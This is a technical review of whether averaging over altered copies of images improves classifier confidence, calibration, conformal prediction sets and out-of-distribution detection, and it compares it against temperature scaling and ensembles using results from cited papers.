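| Method A | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.240 |
| Method B | 60% | 0.24 | 1 | 0% | 0.060 |

Method A has a perfect ECE, but it gives all ten answers the same confidence, so someone with time to check only four would have to pick them at random. With method B, they could check the four answers with the lowest confidence, which are exactly the four mistakes.

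Method B's calibration is also easy to fix. From a few labelled examples, the user could learn that answers at 80% confidence are always right and answers at 30% are always wrong, and adjust the numbers accordingly. No adjustment can make method A's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, because method A gives both the same number.

The Brier score reflects both problems, and it splits neatly into two parts. For groups of answers with the same confidence,

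$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}(c_g - a_g)^2 + \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, a_g(1 - a_g)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of answers in group $g$, $n$ is the total, $c_g$ is the group's confidence and $a_g$ its accuracy. The first sum is the penalty for miscalibration. The second is the penalty for mixing right and wrong answers at the same confidence. The unchanged classifier scores 0.1225 + 0.24. Method A removes the first part and leaves the second untouched, while method B removes the second and leaves 0.06 of the first.

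### A fair comparison

Averaging over altered copies tends to lower confidence, so the natural control is a method that lowers it by the same amount without using copies. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number $T$, can do this. Raising $T$ steadily lowers the average confidence of a single run, so some value of $T$ matches it to the average confidence of the averaged predictions, and finding that value requires no labels. If averaging still has a better AUROC or Brier score than the scaled single run, the copies carried information about individual inputs. Otherwise, temperature scaling would have done as well.

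Method A is this kind of control for method B because both have an average confidence of 60%. If one other class had all the remaining probability, a temperature of about 7.3 would lower a confidence of 95% to 60%.

The control matters for ranking too, because temperature scaling can reorder inputs when there are more than two classes. Outputs of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have 60% confidence, but $T = 2$ lowers the first to 55% and the second to 46%. Temperature scaling might therefore give a small gain in AUROC over an ordinary single run without any copies.

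Tests of averaging should also include a deep ensemble that takes the same amount of computation to run. Running one network on five versions of a picture takes as long as running five networks on the original. Training the ensemble takes five times as much computation as training one network, so this comparison matters most to people who can train their own networks.

A further difficulty is that averaging can change the answers as well as the confidence. Suppose a network gets eight of ten answers right, all at 90% confidence, and makes one mistake at 90% and one at 30%. Its AUROC is 0.75. If averaging corrects the mistake at 30% and gives the new answer a confidence of 50%, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but AUROC falls to 0.44. The remaining mistake is hard to detect because its confidence is 90%, as high as that of any right answer.

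One solution is to keep the original answers, so that only the confidence differs. Another is to compare error rates at a fixed coverage, such as the share of wrong answers among the 70% of inputs with the highest confidence. Both corrected answers and better ranking can lower this error rate.

### Small gains in ranking, and one large one

In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich kept the network's original answer and replaced its confidence with the average probability of that class over the original picture and its altered copies. The copies were mostly small shifts, mirror images, slight rotations and changes in brightness. For each dataset, the pair chose a set of 13 to 40 alterations that worked well on a small labelled sample, then tested it on the remaining pictures. These are the AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong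 ones:

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy | Single run | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-8 | 93.8% | 0.930 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-8 | 74.4% | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| STL-10 (ten kinds of object) | Wide ResNet | 89.1% | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.849 | 0.863 |
| ImageNet | ResNeXt | 79.3% | 0.862 | 0.873 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | VGG-8 | 89.6% | 0.690 | 0.839 |

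Most of the gains are between 0.01 and 0.015. If a user wants at most 1% of accepted answers to be wrong, the ResNeXt could accept 818 more of the 49,000 ImageNet pictures with averaging, or 1.7% of them. On house numbers, the share it could accept rose from 17% to 56%.

Many of the copies in the house-number test shift the picture by up to 14 of its 32 pixels in two directions at once. Using the copies to choose the answer as well lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 76.6%. So copies that make answers worse can still help detect errors, as long as the original answer is kept. Choosing alterations by their effect on accuracy could discard the ones that detect errors best. The size of the gain may be peculiar to this network, though, because a single-run AUROC of 0.690 is very low for a classifier that gets 90% of its answers right.

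Not every alteration helps. Ranking house-number answers by the network's confidence on a mirror image alone gave an AUROC of 0.39, which is worse than guessing. A network that reads house numbers wouldn't normally see mirrored digits.

Training on an alteration seems to make it less useful as a check. The pair trained one Wide ResNet with mirrored pictures and another without them. Adding the mirror image to the confidence estimate raised the AUROC by 0.014 for the network that had never seen mirrored pictures, but by only 0.003 for the other. With the full set of copies, the gains were closer, at 0.018 and 0.013 respectively. These results support the earlier concern that training on masked pictures could make agreement between masked copies less informative. This creates a trade-off, because training on similar alterations also seems to help averaging improve accuracy.

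These experiments lack a control with the same average confidence. Temperature scaling alone might explain part of a 0.01 gain, but it could hardly explain the result on house numbers. The mixed results in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* also suggest that any gain is small.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich also trained four more Wide ResNets to form an ensemble of five. The ensemble's AUROC on STL-10 was 0.922, below the 0.930 of a single network with altered copies. But the single network needed more than 30 runs per picture and the ensemble only five, so the higher AUROC doesn't show that copies are a better use of computation. The ensemble also got more answers right (90.7% against 89.1%), which makes the two AUROCs hard to compare. Adding the copies to the ensemble raised its AUROC to 0.932 without changing its answers, so varying the input apparently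 helps separate right answers from wrong ones beyond what varying the network achieves.

### The same answers with a new confidence

Conde and colleagues designed their method so that the copies can never change the answer. They mix the original output $p_0$ with an output $q$ based on the copies:

$$p = (1 - \omega)\,p_0 + \omega\, q$$

The mixing weight $\omega$ starts at a fixed maximum. If the mixture would change the predicted class, the method lowers $\omega$ until the original class leads again. Suppose $p_0$ is (0.6, 0.4), $q$ is (0.2, 0.8) and the maximum is 0.5. The first mixture is (0.4, 0.6), which would change the answer. Lowering $\omega$ to just below 0.25 restores the original answer, but its confidence falls from 60% to slightly more than 50% because the predictions on the copies favored the second class.

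The team used the same 1,000 labelled pictures to fit the maximum, a weight for each type of alteration, and temperature scaling, which makes temperature scaling a reasonable baseline. All results are for a ResNet-50 trained on either CIFAR or aerial photographs of about 30 kinds of scene. The shifted data are CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise and blur, and aerial photographs from a different collection.

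| Test pictures | Brier, single run | Brier, temperature scaling | Brier, copies | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Aerial | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10, shifted | 0.308 | 0.245 | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.205 |
| Aerial, shifted | 0.317 | 0.262 | 0.252 | 0.200 | 0.190 |

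The first row is good evidence that copies do more than lower confidence. Temperature scaling has a slightly lower ECE, but the method with copies has a Brier score about 8% lower, and both give the same answers. An ECE near 0.01 usually adds little to a Brier score, so most of the difference probably comes from better separation of right and wrong answers. On ordinary aerial photographs, the method with copies has a Brier score 44% lower than temperature scaling, again with the same answers.

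The evidence is weaker on shifted pictures. Temperature scaling alone achieves about three-quarters of the improvement in Brier score on noisy and blurred CIFAR-10, and more than four-fifths on the second aerial collection. The ECE remains close to 0.2 either way but is a little lower with copies, so some of the copies' remaining advantage may just come from lower confidence.

Isotonic regression, another single-run method, does about as well as repeated runs on copies on the shifted CIFAR-10 pictures, with a Brier score of 0.228 against 0.226. It replaces each probability with a fitted value, and a higher original probability never gets a lower new value. On the shifted aerial photographs, it did worse than temperature scaling.

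The team also tried a version with a separate weight for every class and alteration. On CIFAR-100, its Brier score was 0.107 on the pictures used to fit it but 0.135 on the test pictures, a clear sign of overfitting. With a thousand labelled pictures and a hundred classes, the simpler version was better.

Altered copies can also help adjust confidence without averaging. *Improving Classifier Confidence Using Lossy Label-Invariant Transformations* (Jang, Lee and Weimer, 2020) shrinks or darkens pictures, which removes detail but leaves the object recognisable. A good classifier should keep its answer and become less confident. The method sorts pictures into four groups by whether the answer changed and whether the confidence rose, and fits a temperature for each group. It then repeats the process with other amounts of shrinking or darkening.

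The four groups differ in calibration. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the pictures that kept their label and lost confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in about 80% of the settings. ECE was usually highest when shrinking changed the label and raised the confidence. Ordinary temperature scaling gave an overall ECE of 0.020, and using a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.014.

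But the Brier score was 0.000302 with both methods (it is this small because Jang and colleagues also average over the 1,000 classes). On CIFAR, even the best version of their method lowered the score by less than 2% compared with temperature scaling. The copies were useful for identifying groups of pictures that needed different corrections, but they hardly helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

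### Referring doubtful cases to a doctor

A hospital could accept a classifier's confident diagnoses and send the others to a dermatologist. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner tested this use in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (2023). They trained networks on pictures from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, then tested them on pictures from New York and Sydney. Their method fits a temperature on ordinary labelled pictures. At test time, it averages the logits for the original picture and four altered copies, then applies that temperature.

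The table shows results for a ResNet-34 on the 830 New York pictures. "Accepted" means that the confidence was above the threshold.

| Threshold | Accepted, single run | Right | Accepted, with copies | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 794 | 71.5% | 787 | 73.7% |
| 70% | 676 | 74.1% | 674 | 75.2% |
| 75% | 612 | 74.8% | 612 | 77.1% |
| 80% | 540 | 75.2% | 540 | 78.7% |
| 95% | 130 | 83.8% | 119 | 85.7% |

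Both columns include temperature scaling. With only two classes, temperature scaling can't change how the pictures rank by confidence, only how many each threshold accepts. Without scaling, the network accepted 666 pictures at a threshold of 95% and got 74.3% of them right. With scaling, it accepted 676 at a threshold of 70% and got 74.1% right. These must be almost the same pictures. The higher accuracy that Hekler and colleagues credit to temperature scaling at every threshold comes from rejecting more pictures.

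The copies raise accuracy even when both methods accept the same number of pictures, giving about 14 more right answers at the 75% threshold and 19 more at the 80% threshold. Accuracy is already 2.2 points higher at the 55% threshold, where both methods accept nearly every picture, so much of the benefit seems to come from better answers. Better ranking by confidence seems to contribute less, and less consistently.

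This classifier is also weak to begin with. Of the New York pictures, 614 show harmless moles, so a program that always answered "harmless" would be right 74% of the time, though it would miss every melanoma. The comparison shows that the network's confidence is of little use at most of these thresholds.

On skin pictures from the familiar hospitals, the copies worsened the average ECE of nine networks from 0.027 to 0.033 but improved their average Brier score from 0.212 to 0.193. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.9%, which explains part of the improvement in Brier score. The higher ECE may come from fitting the temperature to single runs and then applying it to averaged logits, which can be systematically smaller. Fitting the temperature after averaging would avoid this.

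### When confidence falls too far

Lowering the confidence of a well-calibrated network makes its calibration worse. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, and averaging raises its accuracy to 91% but lowers its average confidence to 80%. The network is now underconfident by 11 points. The risk is greater for networks like ConvNeXt, which are already underconfident on familiar pictures.

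Medeiros reports that averaging raised the small convolutional network's ECE on blood cells from 0.011 to 0.136. Accuracy also fell, from 94.5% to 79.8% with 50 copies. If the ECE of 0.136 comes from the same run, the average confidence could have been anywhere from about 66% to 93%. The network may have become underconfident, or it may have stayed confident while its answers got worse. ECE doesn't distinguish between these, though the second would be much more dangerous for a user.

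By contrast, ECE for the ResNet-18 on skin lesions fell from 0.196 to 0.039. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, so nearly all of the improvement must come from lower confidence. Temperature scaling might have achieved the same with one run per image. Medeiros tested neither temperature scaling nor whether errors received lower confidence than correct answers, so the result is not evidence that the masked copies helped identify mistakes.

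A user with labelled pictures can easily correct underconfidence caused by averaging. Fitting a temperature to the averaged predictions would undo a general drop in confidence, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence. Without labelled pictures, a user can't tell whether the drop was needed.

### Sets of classes with a guarantee

Instead of a single diagnosis, a doctor may prefer a short list that nearly always includes the right one. Conformal prediction produces such lists from a classifier's probabilities and guarantees how often they include the correct class. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, tested whether using altered copies of the input makes the lists shorter.

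The method needs labelled pictures that played no part in training. For each one, it computes a score for the correct class $y$:

$$s(x, y) = \sum_{k:\, p_k > p_y} p_k + u\, p_y$$

The sum is the total probability of all classes ranked above $y$, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A high score means that the network gave a lot of probability to wrong classes ranked above the right one.

With 99 labelled pictures and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For a new picture, the list contains every class whose score is below the threshold. If the network gives "fire engine" 0.60, "bus" 0.25, "tram" 0.10 and "crossword puzzle" 0.05, and $u$ is 0.5, their scores are 0.30, 0.725, 0.90 and 0.975. With a threshold of 0.8, the list is "fire engine" and "bus".

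The guarantee comes from ranking the new picture's score for its correct class together with the other 99 scores. If the 100 pictures are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the correct class. This holds even for a terrible classifier, though its lists will be very long.

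The 90% is an average over pictures. The lists might include the right class 99% of the time for easy pictures and much less often for hard ones. The argument fails if the new picture comes from a different source than the pictures used to set the threshold. Fog, for example, tends to push the correct class further down the ranking, which raises its score, so fewer than 90% of the scores for foggy pictures will be below a threshold set on clear ones.

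Shanmugam and colleagues replaced the single-run probabilities with a weighted combination of the probabilities from the original picture and 12 altered copies. They learned the weights on a fifth of the labelled pictures and set the threshold on the rest. Using the same pictures for both could break exchangeability, because the weights would suit those pictures better than new ones. The table shows the average number of classes on the list for a ResNet-50, using a version of the score that also penalises long lists.

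| Target | ImageNet, single run | ImageNet, copies | iNaturalist, single run | iNaturalist, copies | Birds, single run | Birds, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5.6 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 37.8 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 53.2 | 15.3 | 14.0 |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and this version of iNaturalist has 10,000 species. The bird dataset has 200 classes but far fewer labelled pictures, which may be why the benefit there is less reliable.

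Much of the gain takes little extra computation. At the 99% target on ImageNet, a plain average over the original, one slightly shifted crop and one mirror image cut the list to 31.7 classes, almost as short as with 12 learned alterations. With the larger set, a ResNet-101 gave a list of 25.7 classes, shorter than the 29.6 from a ResNet-152 without altered copies. But 13 runs of a ResNet-101 take much more computation than one run of a ResNet-152. The team didn't compare the method with a deep ensemble.

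Shorter lists seem to be partly a result of lower confidence. The team found that averaging helped more with a score that has no penalty for long lists, and they attribute this to averaging reducing overconfidence. The penalty has a similar effect, so it leaves less for averaging to improve.

Another of their measurements rules out this explanation for at least some of the gain. They calculated how many top-ranked classes a list needs to reach the target if every picture gets a list of the same length. On ImageNet and iNaturalist, the lists needed fewer classes with copies. Temperature scaling can't produce this result, because it doesn't change the order of the classes for a picture.

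The copies must therefore contain information about the correct class, even where the network's top answer stays wrong. For example, averaging might move the correct class from 200th place to 100th, which doesn't change accuracy but shortens a list that has to include that class. Only 3% of the lists that became shorter were for pictures whose top answer averaging had corrected. Measures based only on the most probable class don't capture this benefit.

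The team also set thresholds on clean pictures and tested them on four kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C. The lists were about 14% shorter on average with copies and included the correct class at least as often as without them. This is useful evidence about how the two methods compare on shifted inputs, but neither is guaranteed to reach the target on them.

### Severe shift

Temperature scaling and deep ensembles also have limits as standards of comparison. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with newer networks for satellite and aerial pictures. They took 16 encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features, kept their weights fixed and trained only a small final part for each task. They then simulated realistic disturbances such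 as cloud.

On two sets of colour pictures, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.023 in clear conditions and 0.44 under severe cloud. For encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, the average rose from 0.024 to 0.25. Because the two groups were almost the same in clear conditions, a test without shift would not have revealed this difference.

Neither temperature scaling nor deep ensembles could correct the loss of calibration. A third method, which replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process (a statistical model whose uncertainty can grow as inputs get further from the training data), roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. This resembles method A in the opening example, where lowering confidence overall helps only if the network was already overconfident.

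The ensemble result may not apply to ensembles of separate networks. Lehmann and colleagues never changed the encoders' weights, so the members of each ensemble presumably shared one encoder and differed only in the final layer. If cloud distorts the shared features, every member receives the same distorted input and may well make the same mistake.

Test-time augmentation has a similar weakness, since every shifted or mirrored copy of a cloudy picture is still cloudy. Lehmann and colleagues didn't test it, but under their heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15% while nearly all the answers were still confident enough for a user to accept them. To be useful there, averaging would have to lower the confidence of most answers while keeping the few correct ones near the top, which would take much more than a 0.01 improvement in the ranking.

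## Whether disagreement between copies reveals inputs of no known class

No answer is right for a novel-class input, so the most a method can do is flag the picture for a human.

The simplest way to detect inputs of no known class is the baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel, which flags any input whose softmax confidence is below a threshold. A user can set the threshold with familiar pictures alone, for instance so that 95% of them pass. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) measured how many novel-class pictures also pass, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. At the 95% threshold, 34.7% of crops from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures, passed as familiar. The AUROC was 0.953, so a detector with a high AUROC can still pass a third of the unfamiliar pictures.

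### A small step towards higher confidence

The same paper introduced ODIN, the best-known detector that alters the input. It works on an ordinary trained network:

1. Run the network, divide the logits by a high temperature $T$, such as 1,000, and take the largest softmax output $S$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log S$, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $S$.
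4. Run the network on the altered picture at the same temperature.
5. Flag the picture if the new score is below a threshold.

The third step is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\big)$$

and for a small $\varepsilon$ its effect on the score is approximately

$$\log S(\tilde{x}; T) \approx \log S(x; T) + \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla_x \log S(x; T) \rVert_1$$

where the last term adds up the sizes of the gradient over all pixel values. Suppose two pictures both score 60%, and these sums are 40 for the familiar one and 10 for the unfamiliar one. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the scores rise to 62.4% and 60.6%, and a threshold can now separate them.

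Liang and colleagues found that familiar pictures tend to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones, even when both start with the same score. They don't establish why, but a plausible reason is that training tunes the network to patterns in familiar pictures, so strengthening those patterns changes the output more.

At $T = 1$, confidence depends mostly on the logits closest to the top one, but at a very high $T$ it depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. A dog looks like a cat but nothing like a truck, so its logits for four classes might be 10, 8, 0 and 0. An unfamiliar picture might get 10, 6, 6 and 6. At $T = 1$, the dog's confidence is 88% and the unfamiliar picture's is 95%, which is the wrong order. At $T = 1{,}000$, the scores are 25.14% and 25.08%, which is the right order, although the numbers are useless as confidence.

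The original results were impressive. On the Tiny ImageNet crops, the share that passed as familiar fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The gains depended heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input, though, as these AUROCs for a DenseNet trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes show:

| Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax confidence | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| The other 20 classes of CIFAR-100 | 0.766 | 0.778 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 0.768 | 0.917 |
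| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 0.834 | 0.962 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.804 | 0.996 |

ODIN detects noise almost perfectly but barely improves on softmax for new classes from the same collection. At the threshold that passes 95% of familiar pictures, 81% of the pictures from the other 20 classes also passed, compared with 84% for softmax. The team chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ for each set of unfamiliar pictures using 1,000 pictures from that set, which a user couldn't do without knowing what kind of unfamiliar pictures to expect. They report that the choice of tuning pictures made little difference.

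### Near and far

Researchers now usually separate near cases, which resemble the known classes, from far cases, which differ more obviously. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared about 40 detection methods this way in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). For CIFAR-10, the near cases were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far cases were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. They tuned each method on a separate set of unfamiliar images. They also dropped the shrunken version of Tiny ImageNet used in ODIN's original tests, because obvious artefacts in its images make detection trivial.

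The table gives AUROCs for methods that work on an already trained network. All except ODIN need only a single run.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.771 | 0.876 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
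| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

Energy is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over all logits, so unlike softmax, it falls when every logit is low. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far a picture's features are from those of training pictures. ASH removes the weaker activations in a late layer before computing a score.

The four benchmarks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class version of ImageNet. ODIN did worse than plain softmax on near cases in all four, but better on far cases in three. On ImageNet's far cases, the energy score matched ODIN without a gradient or a second run. No method was best on every benchmark, and ASH was the best in the table on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10.

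For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far by how well detectors did on them, so the near scores are lower partly by definition. But even the best of these methods scored only 0.022 above plain softmax on the near cases. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that the choice of unfamiliar inputs affected results more than the choice of method. They consider some benchmarks trivial and say others contain practically undetectable cases.

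Many detectors also respond more to a change in image style than to a new class. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) trained networks on photographs of some classes, then tested four detectors on photographs of new classes and on sketches of both known and new ones. Photographs of new classes were harder to detect than sketches, even sketches of known classes. A user would usually want the opposite, since the network might still label a sketch of a known class correctly. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue for this reason that tests should use new classes in a familiar setting instead of a different dataset.

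### Comparing the copies

Disagreement methods compare the outputs from different copies of a picture, unlike ODIN, which uses only the score from its second run. The expectation is that mirroring, cropping or masking a picture leaves the outputs similar if its class is familiar, but not if its class is novel. *Anomaly Detection with Test Time Augmentation and Consistency Evaluation* (He, Teng and Yuan, 2022) takes this approach. Feature squeezing, an older, related method, flags adversarial pictures whose label changes after smoothing or a reduction in the number of colours, as *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* notes.

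Counting changed labels is a crude way to measure disagreement. If the output is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a picture and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for its mirror image, the second and third classes have swapped places, but the top class, the confidence and the entropy are the same. *TriScore* (2026) therefore compares the full outputs for a picture, its mirror image and a slightly tighter crop, and combines the result with two other scores. *AdaSCALE* (2025) instead changes a picture slightly and checks whether the strongest signals inside the network stay in the same positions. These signals move more often when the picture is unfamiliar.

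Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) tested near cases by removing two of the ten classes from STL-10, training a classifier on the other eight, and trying to detect pictures from the missing two. Across ten different pairs of removed classes, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.715. A small detector trained on the classifier's logits for the original picture reached 0.716, and adding five altered copies raised it to 0.762. The copies therefore seem to account for nearly all of the gain over softmax confidence.

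However, misclassified familiar pictures also counted as novel, and the classifier was right on only 57% of familiar pictures. With equal numbers from each class, 100 test pictures would include 20 from the missing classes and about 34 misclassified familiar ones. Most of the "novel" pictures were therefore ordinary mistakes, and the gain may come largely from detecting them. The detector also needed examples of novelty to learn from. Producing them required 28 more classifiers for each pair of missing classes, each trained without two of the eight known classes.

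For inputs far from the training classes, the benefit of using copies depended on training the detector with examples of unfamiliar inputs. With a classifier trained on STL-10, softmax confidence detected pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.818. The detector that used copies reached 0.825 when trained only on familiar pictures, and 0.898 when its training also included CIFAR-100 pictures as examples of unfamiliar inputs.

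Results from medicine are less encouraging. *TTA-OOD* (Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on endoscopy images of three healthy landmarks and counted five kinds of diseased or treated tissue as novel. It scored mirrored or recoloured copies in place of the originals. For a ResNet-18, the best alteration raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.876 to 0.880. For a vision transformer, the AUROC was 0.859 on the original images and ranged from 0.852 to 0.871 on the copies, depending on the alteration. All seven combinations of alterations tested lowered the AUROC of a score based on distance to the known classes' features.

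They describe the improvement as consistent, but these AUROCs don't support that. Some results at a fixed threshold did improve. With one combination, the share of diseased pictures that passed as healthy fell from 26.3% to 20.3% for their best transformer score. But they picked that combination by its result on the test pictures, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) cites an earlier evaluation in which test-time augmentation reliably detected changes of context but did poorly on new classes.

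An alteration can also make a familiar input look unfamiliar, which causes false alarms. *Boosting Anomaly Detection Using Unsupervised Diverse Test-Time Augmentation* (2021) builds the altered versions from data similar to the test input to try to avoid this. Fog or blur can also cause false alarms, because predictions on copies of a foggy photo of a dog may disagree even though "dog" is a known class. When Zhang and colleagues counted such shifted pictures as familiar, all the current detectors they tested performed much worse.

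Their benchmark applies 20 methods to an already trained network, and none of them compares altered copies this way. The STL-10 and endoscopy results come from different networks and datasets, so they can't show whether disagreement detects inputs of no known class better than energy, nearest neighbours or ASH.

### Filling in what the mask hides

A second network can also be trained to fill in the masked part of a picture. If it has learned to repair only familiar pictures, it should restore a masked cat well and a masked bear badly, so a poor repair would suggest that the input belongs to no known class. *SR-OOD* (2023) builds a detector on such repairs. Moving the mask from the centre of CIFAR-10 pictures towards the edge made little difference to its results. The object is usually near the centre, so the repair may depend on the background about as much as on the object. The paper's own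 explanation is that its training process stops the network from copying its input. It also acknowledges that the detector has trouble with unfamiliar inputs whose content resembles the training data.

Masked reconstruction has produced a much stronger result when used for training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, trained a vision transformer to fill in hidden patches, then trained it further on labelled pictures. At test time the model runs once on the unmasked picture, and the score is the distance between the picture's features and those of the known classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the novel ones, a standard near-OOD test, the AUROC was 0.983.

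Training the network only to fill in masked patches gave an AUROC of 0.422, worse than guessing. Further training on CIFAR-100 labels raised it to 0.837, and adding training on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection, between those two steps gave the full 0.983. Using softmax confidence as the score for the final network gave only 0.811, so the choice of score also mattered. Replacing the patch-filling step with ordinary classification lowered the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.935, so masked training did help. ImageNet-21k has thousands of everyday categories and very likely includes CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so these classes were probably "novel" only in that the final list of labels left them out.

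### Two flattering tests

Many papers use random noise as the unfamiliar input. If a network with 1,000 classes gives them all nearly equal probability when shown noise, plain softmax already separates noise from photographs, and a new method has almost no room to improve on it. This is common but not guaranteed. Liang and colleagues found that softmax detected Gaussian noise with AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.995 for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, but only 0.818 and 0.843 for the same designs trained on CIFAR-100, even though CIFAR-100 has more classes.

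Detecting noise is very weak evidence that a method can detect new animals or diseases, even when softmax detects noise poorly. In the 80-class experiment, ODIN raised the AUROC by 0.19 on noise but only 0.01 on new classes. Simple training data can also make a test easy. Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, add a "garbage" class to a classifier, fill it with noise at first, and later add uncertain pictures that a second network generates. They report near-perfect detection for networks trained on handwritten digits or small pictures of clothes. Most other datasets look very different from these, so the result may not extend to photographs.

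The other flattering test reports only that average entropy rises on unfamiliar inputs, as in the block-masking results on noise. Suppose a test has two familiar and two novel pictures:

| | Entropy, familiar | Entropy, novel | Average, novel | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Everything rises by 0.3 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6, 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| One novel picture rises a lot | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 1.8 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
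| Both novel pictures overtake | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.6, 1.2 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A rise in entropy on novel pictures doesn't help detect them if entropy rises just as much on familiar ones. The third row shows that the ranking can stay the same even when average entropy rises more on novel pictures than on familiar ones. The last row has the smallest rise in average entropy and is the only one where detection improves.

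Pokhrel and colleagues report that flipping pictures both ways raised the average novelty score on diseased pictures by 40%, from 6.70 to 9.41, but they give no average for healthy ones. With the same score, the flips barely changed detection, raising the AUROC by 0.007 for the ResNet-18 and lowering it by 0.009 for the transformer. *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (2024) makes the more relevant comparison, between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. It reports that corrupting pictures lowers confidence on both, but can lower it significantly more on the unfamiliar ones. Its detector uses that difference by averaging confidence over the original and corrupted copies.

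### Animals that look alike

Disagreement between masked copies is most promising when a small, local feature causes the false confidence. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) tested 16 detection methods on skin photographs with rulers in them and breast scans with written annotations. These additions could make the network as confident as it was on familiar pictures, apparently because they resembled patterns it had learned to use. A mask that covers the ruler removes the cause, so the output should change unless hundreds of other copies outweigh that one.

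Disagreement between masked copies may not reveal an unknown animal that resembles a known one. Suppose a network trained to tell horses from cows is given a picture of a donkey. The body adds 3 to the log-odds of "horse" over "cow", the legs add 2, and the long ears subtract 1. The total is 4, so the network gives "horse" a probability of 98%. Hiding the legs lowers this to 88% and hiding the body lowers it to 73%, but the answer stays the same. Hiding the ears raises it to 99%, because the mask covers the only sign that the animal isn't a horse. A real horse could easily produce the same pattern of small changes.

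Li and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers in general. Training rewards a network for finding patterns that distinguish the known classes, so the network easily mistakes a novel animal with those patterns for a known one. Training doesn't require it to detect donkey ears if no other class has them.

The STL-10 experiment gives a rough idea of how often this matters. When ships and trucks were missing and cars and aeroplanes were known, the detector with copies had an AUROC of 0.691, its lowest across the ten pairs of missing classes, but still above the 0.637 it reached without copies. The copies helped most when cars and cats were missing and trucks and dogs were known, raising the AUROC from 0.724 to 0.780. Resemblance to a known class therefore doesn't always defeat the method. But most of the cases to detect were ordinary mistakes, so neither result shows how many of the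 unknown cars or trucks the detector caught.
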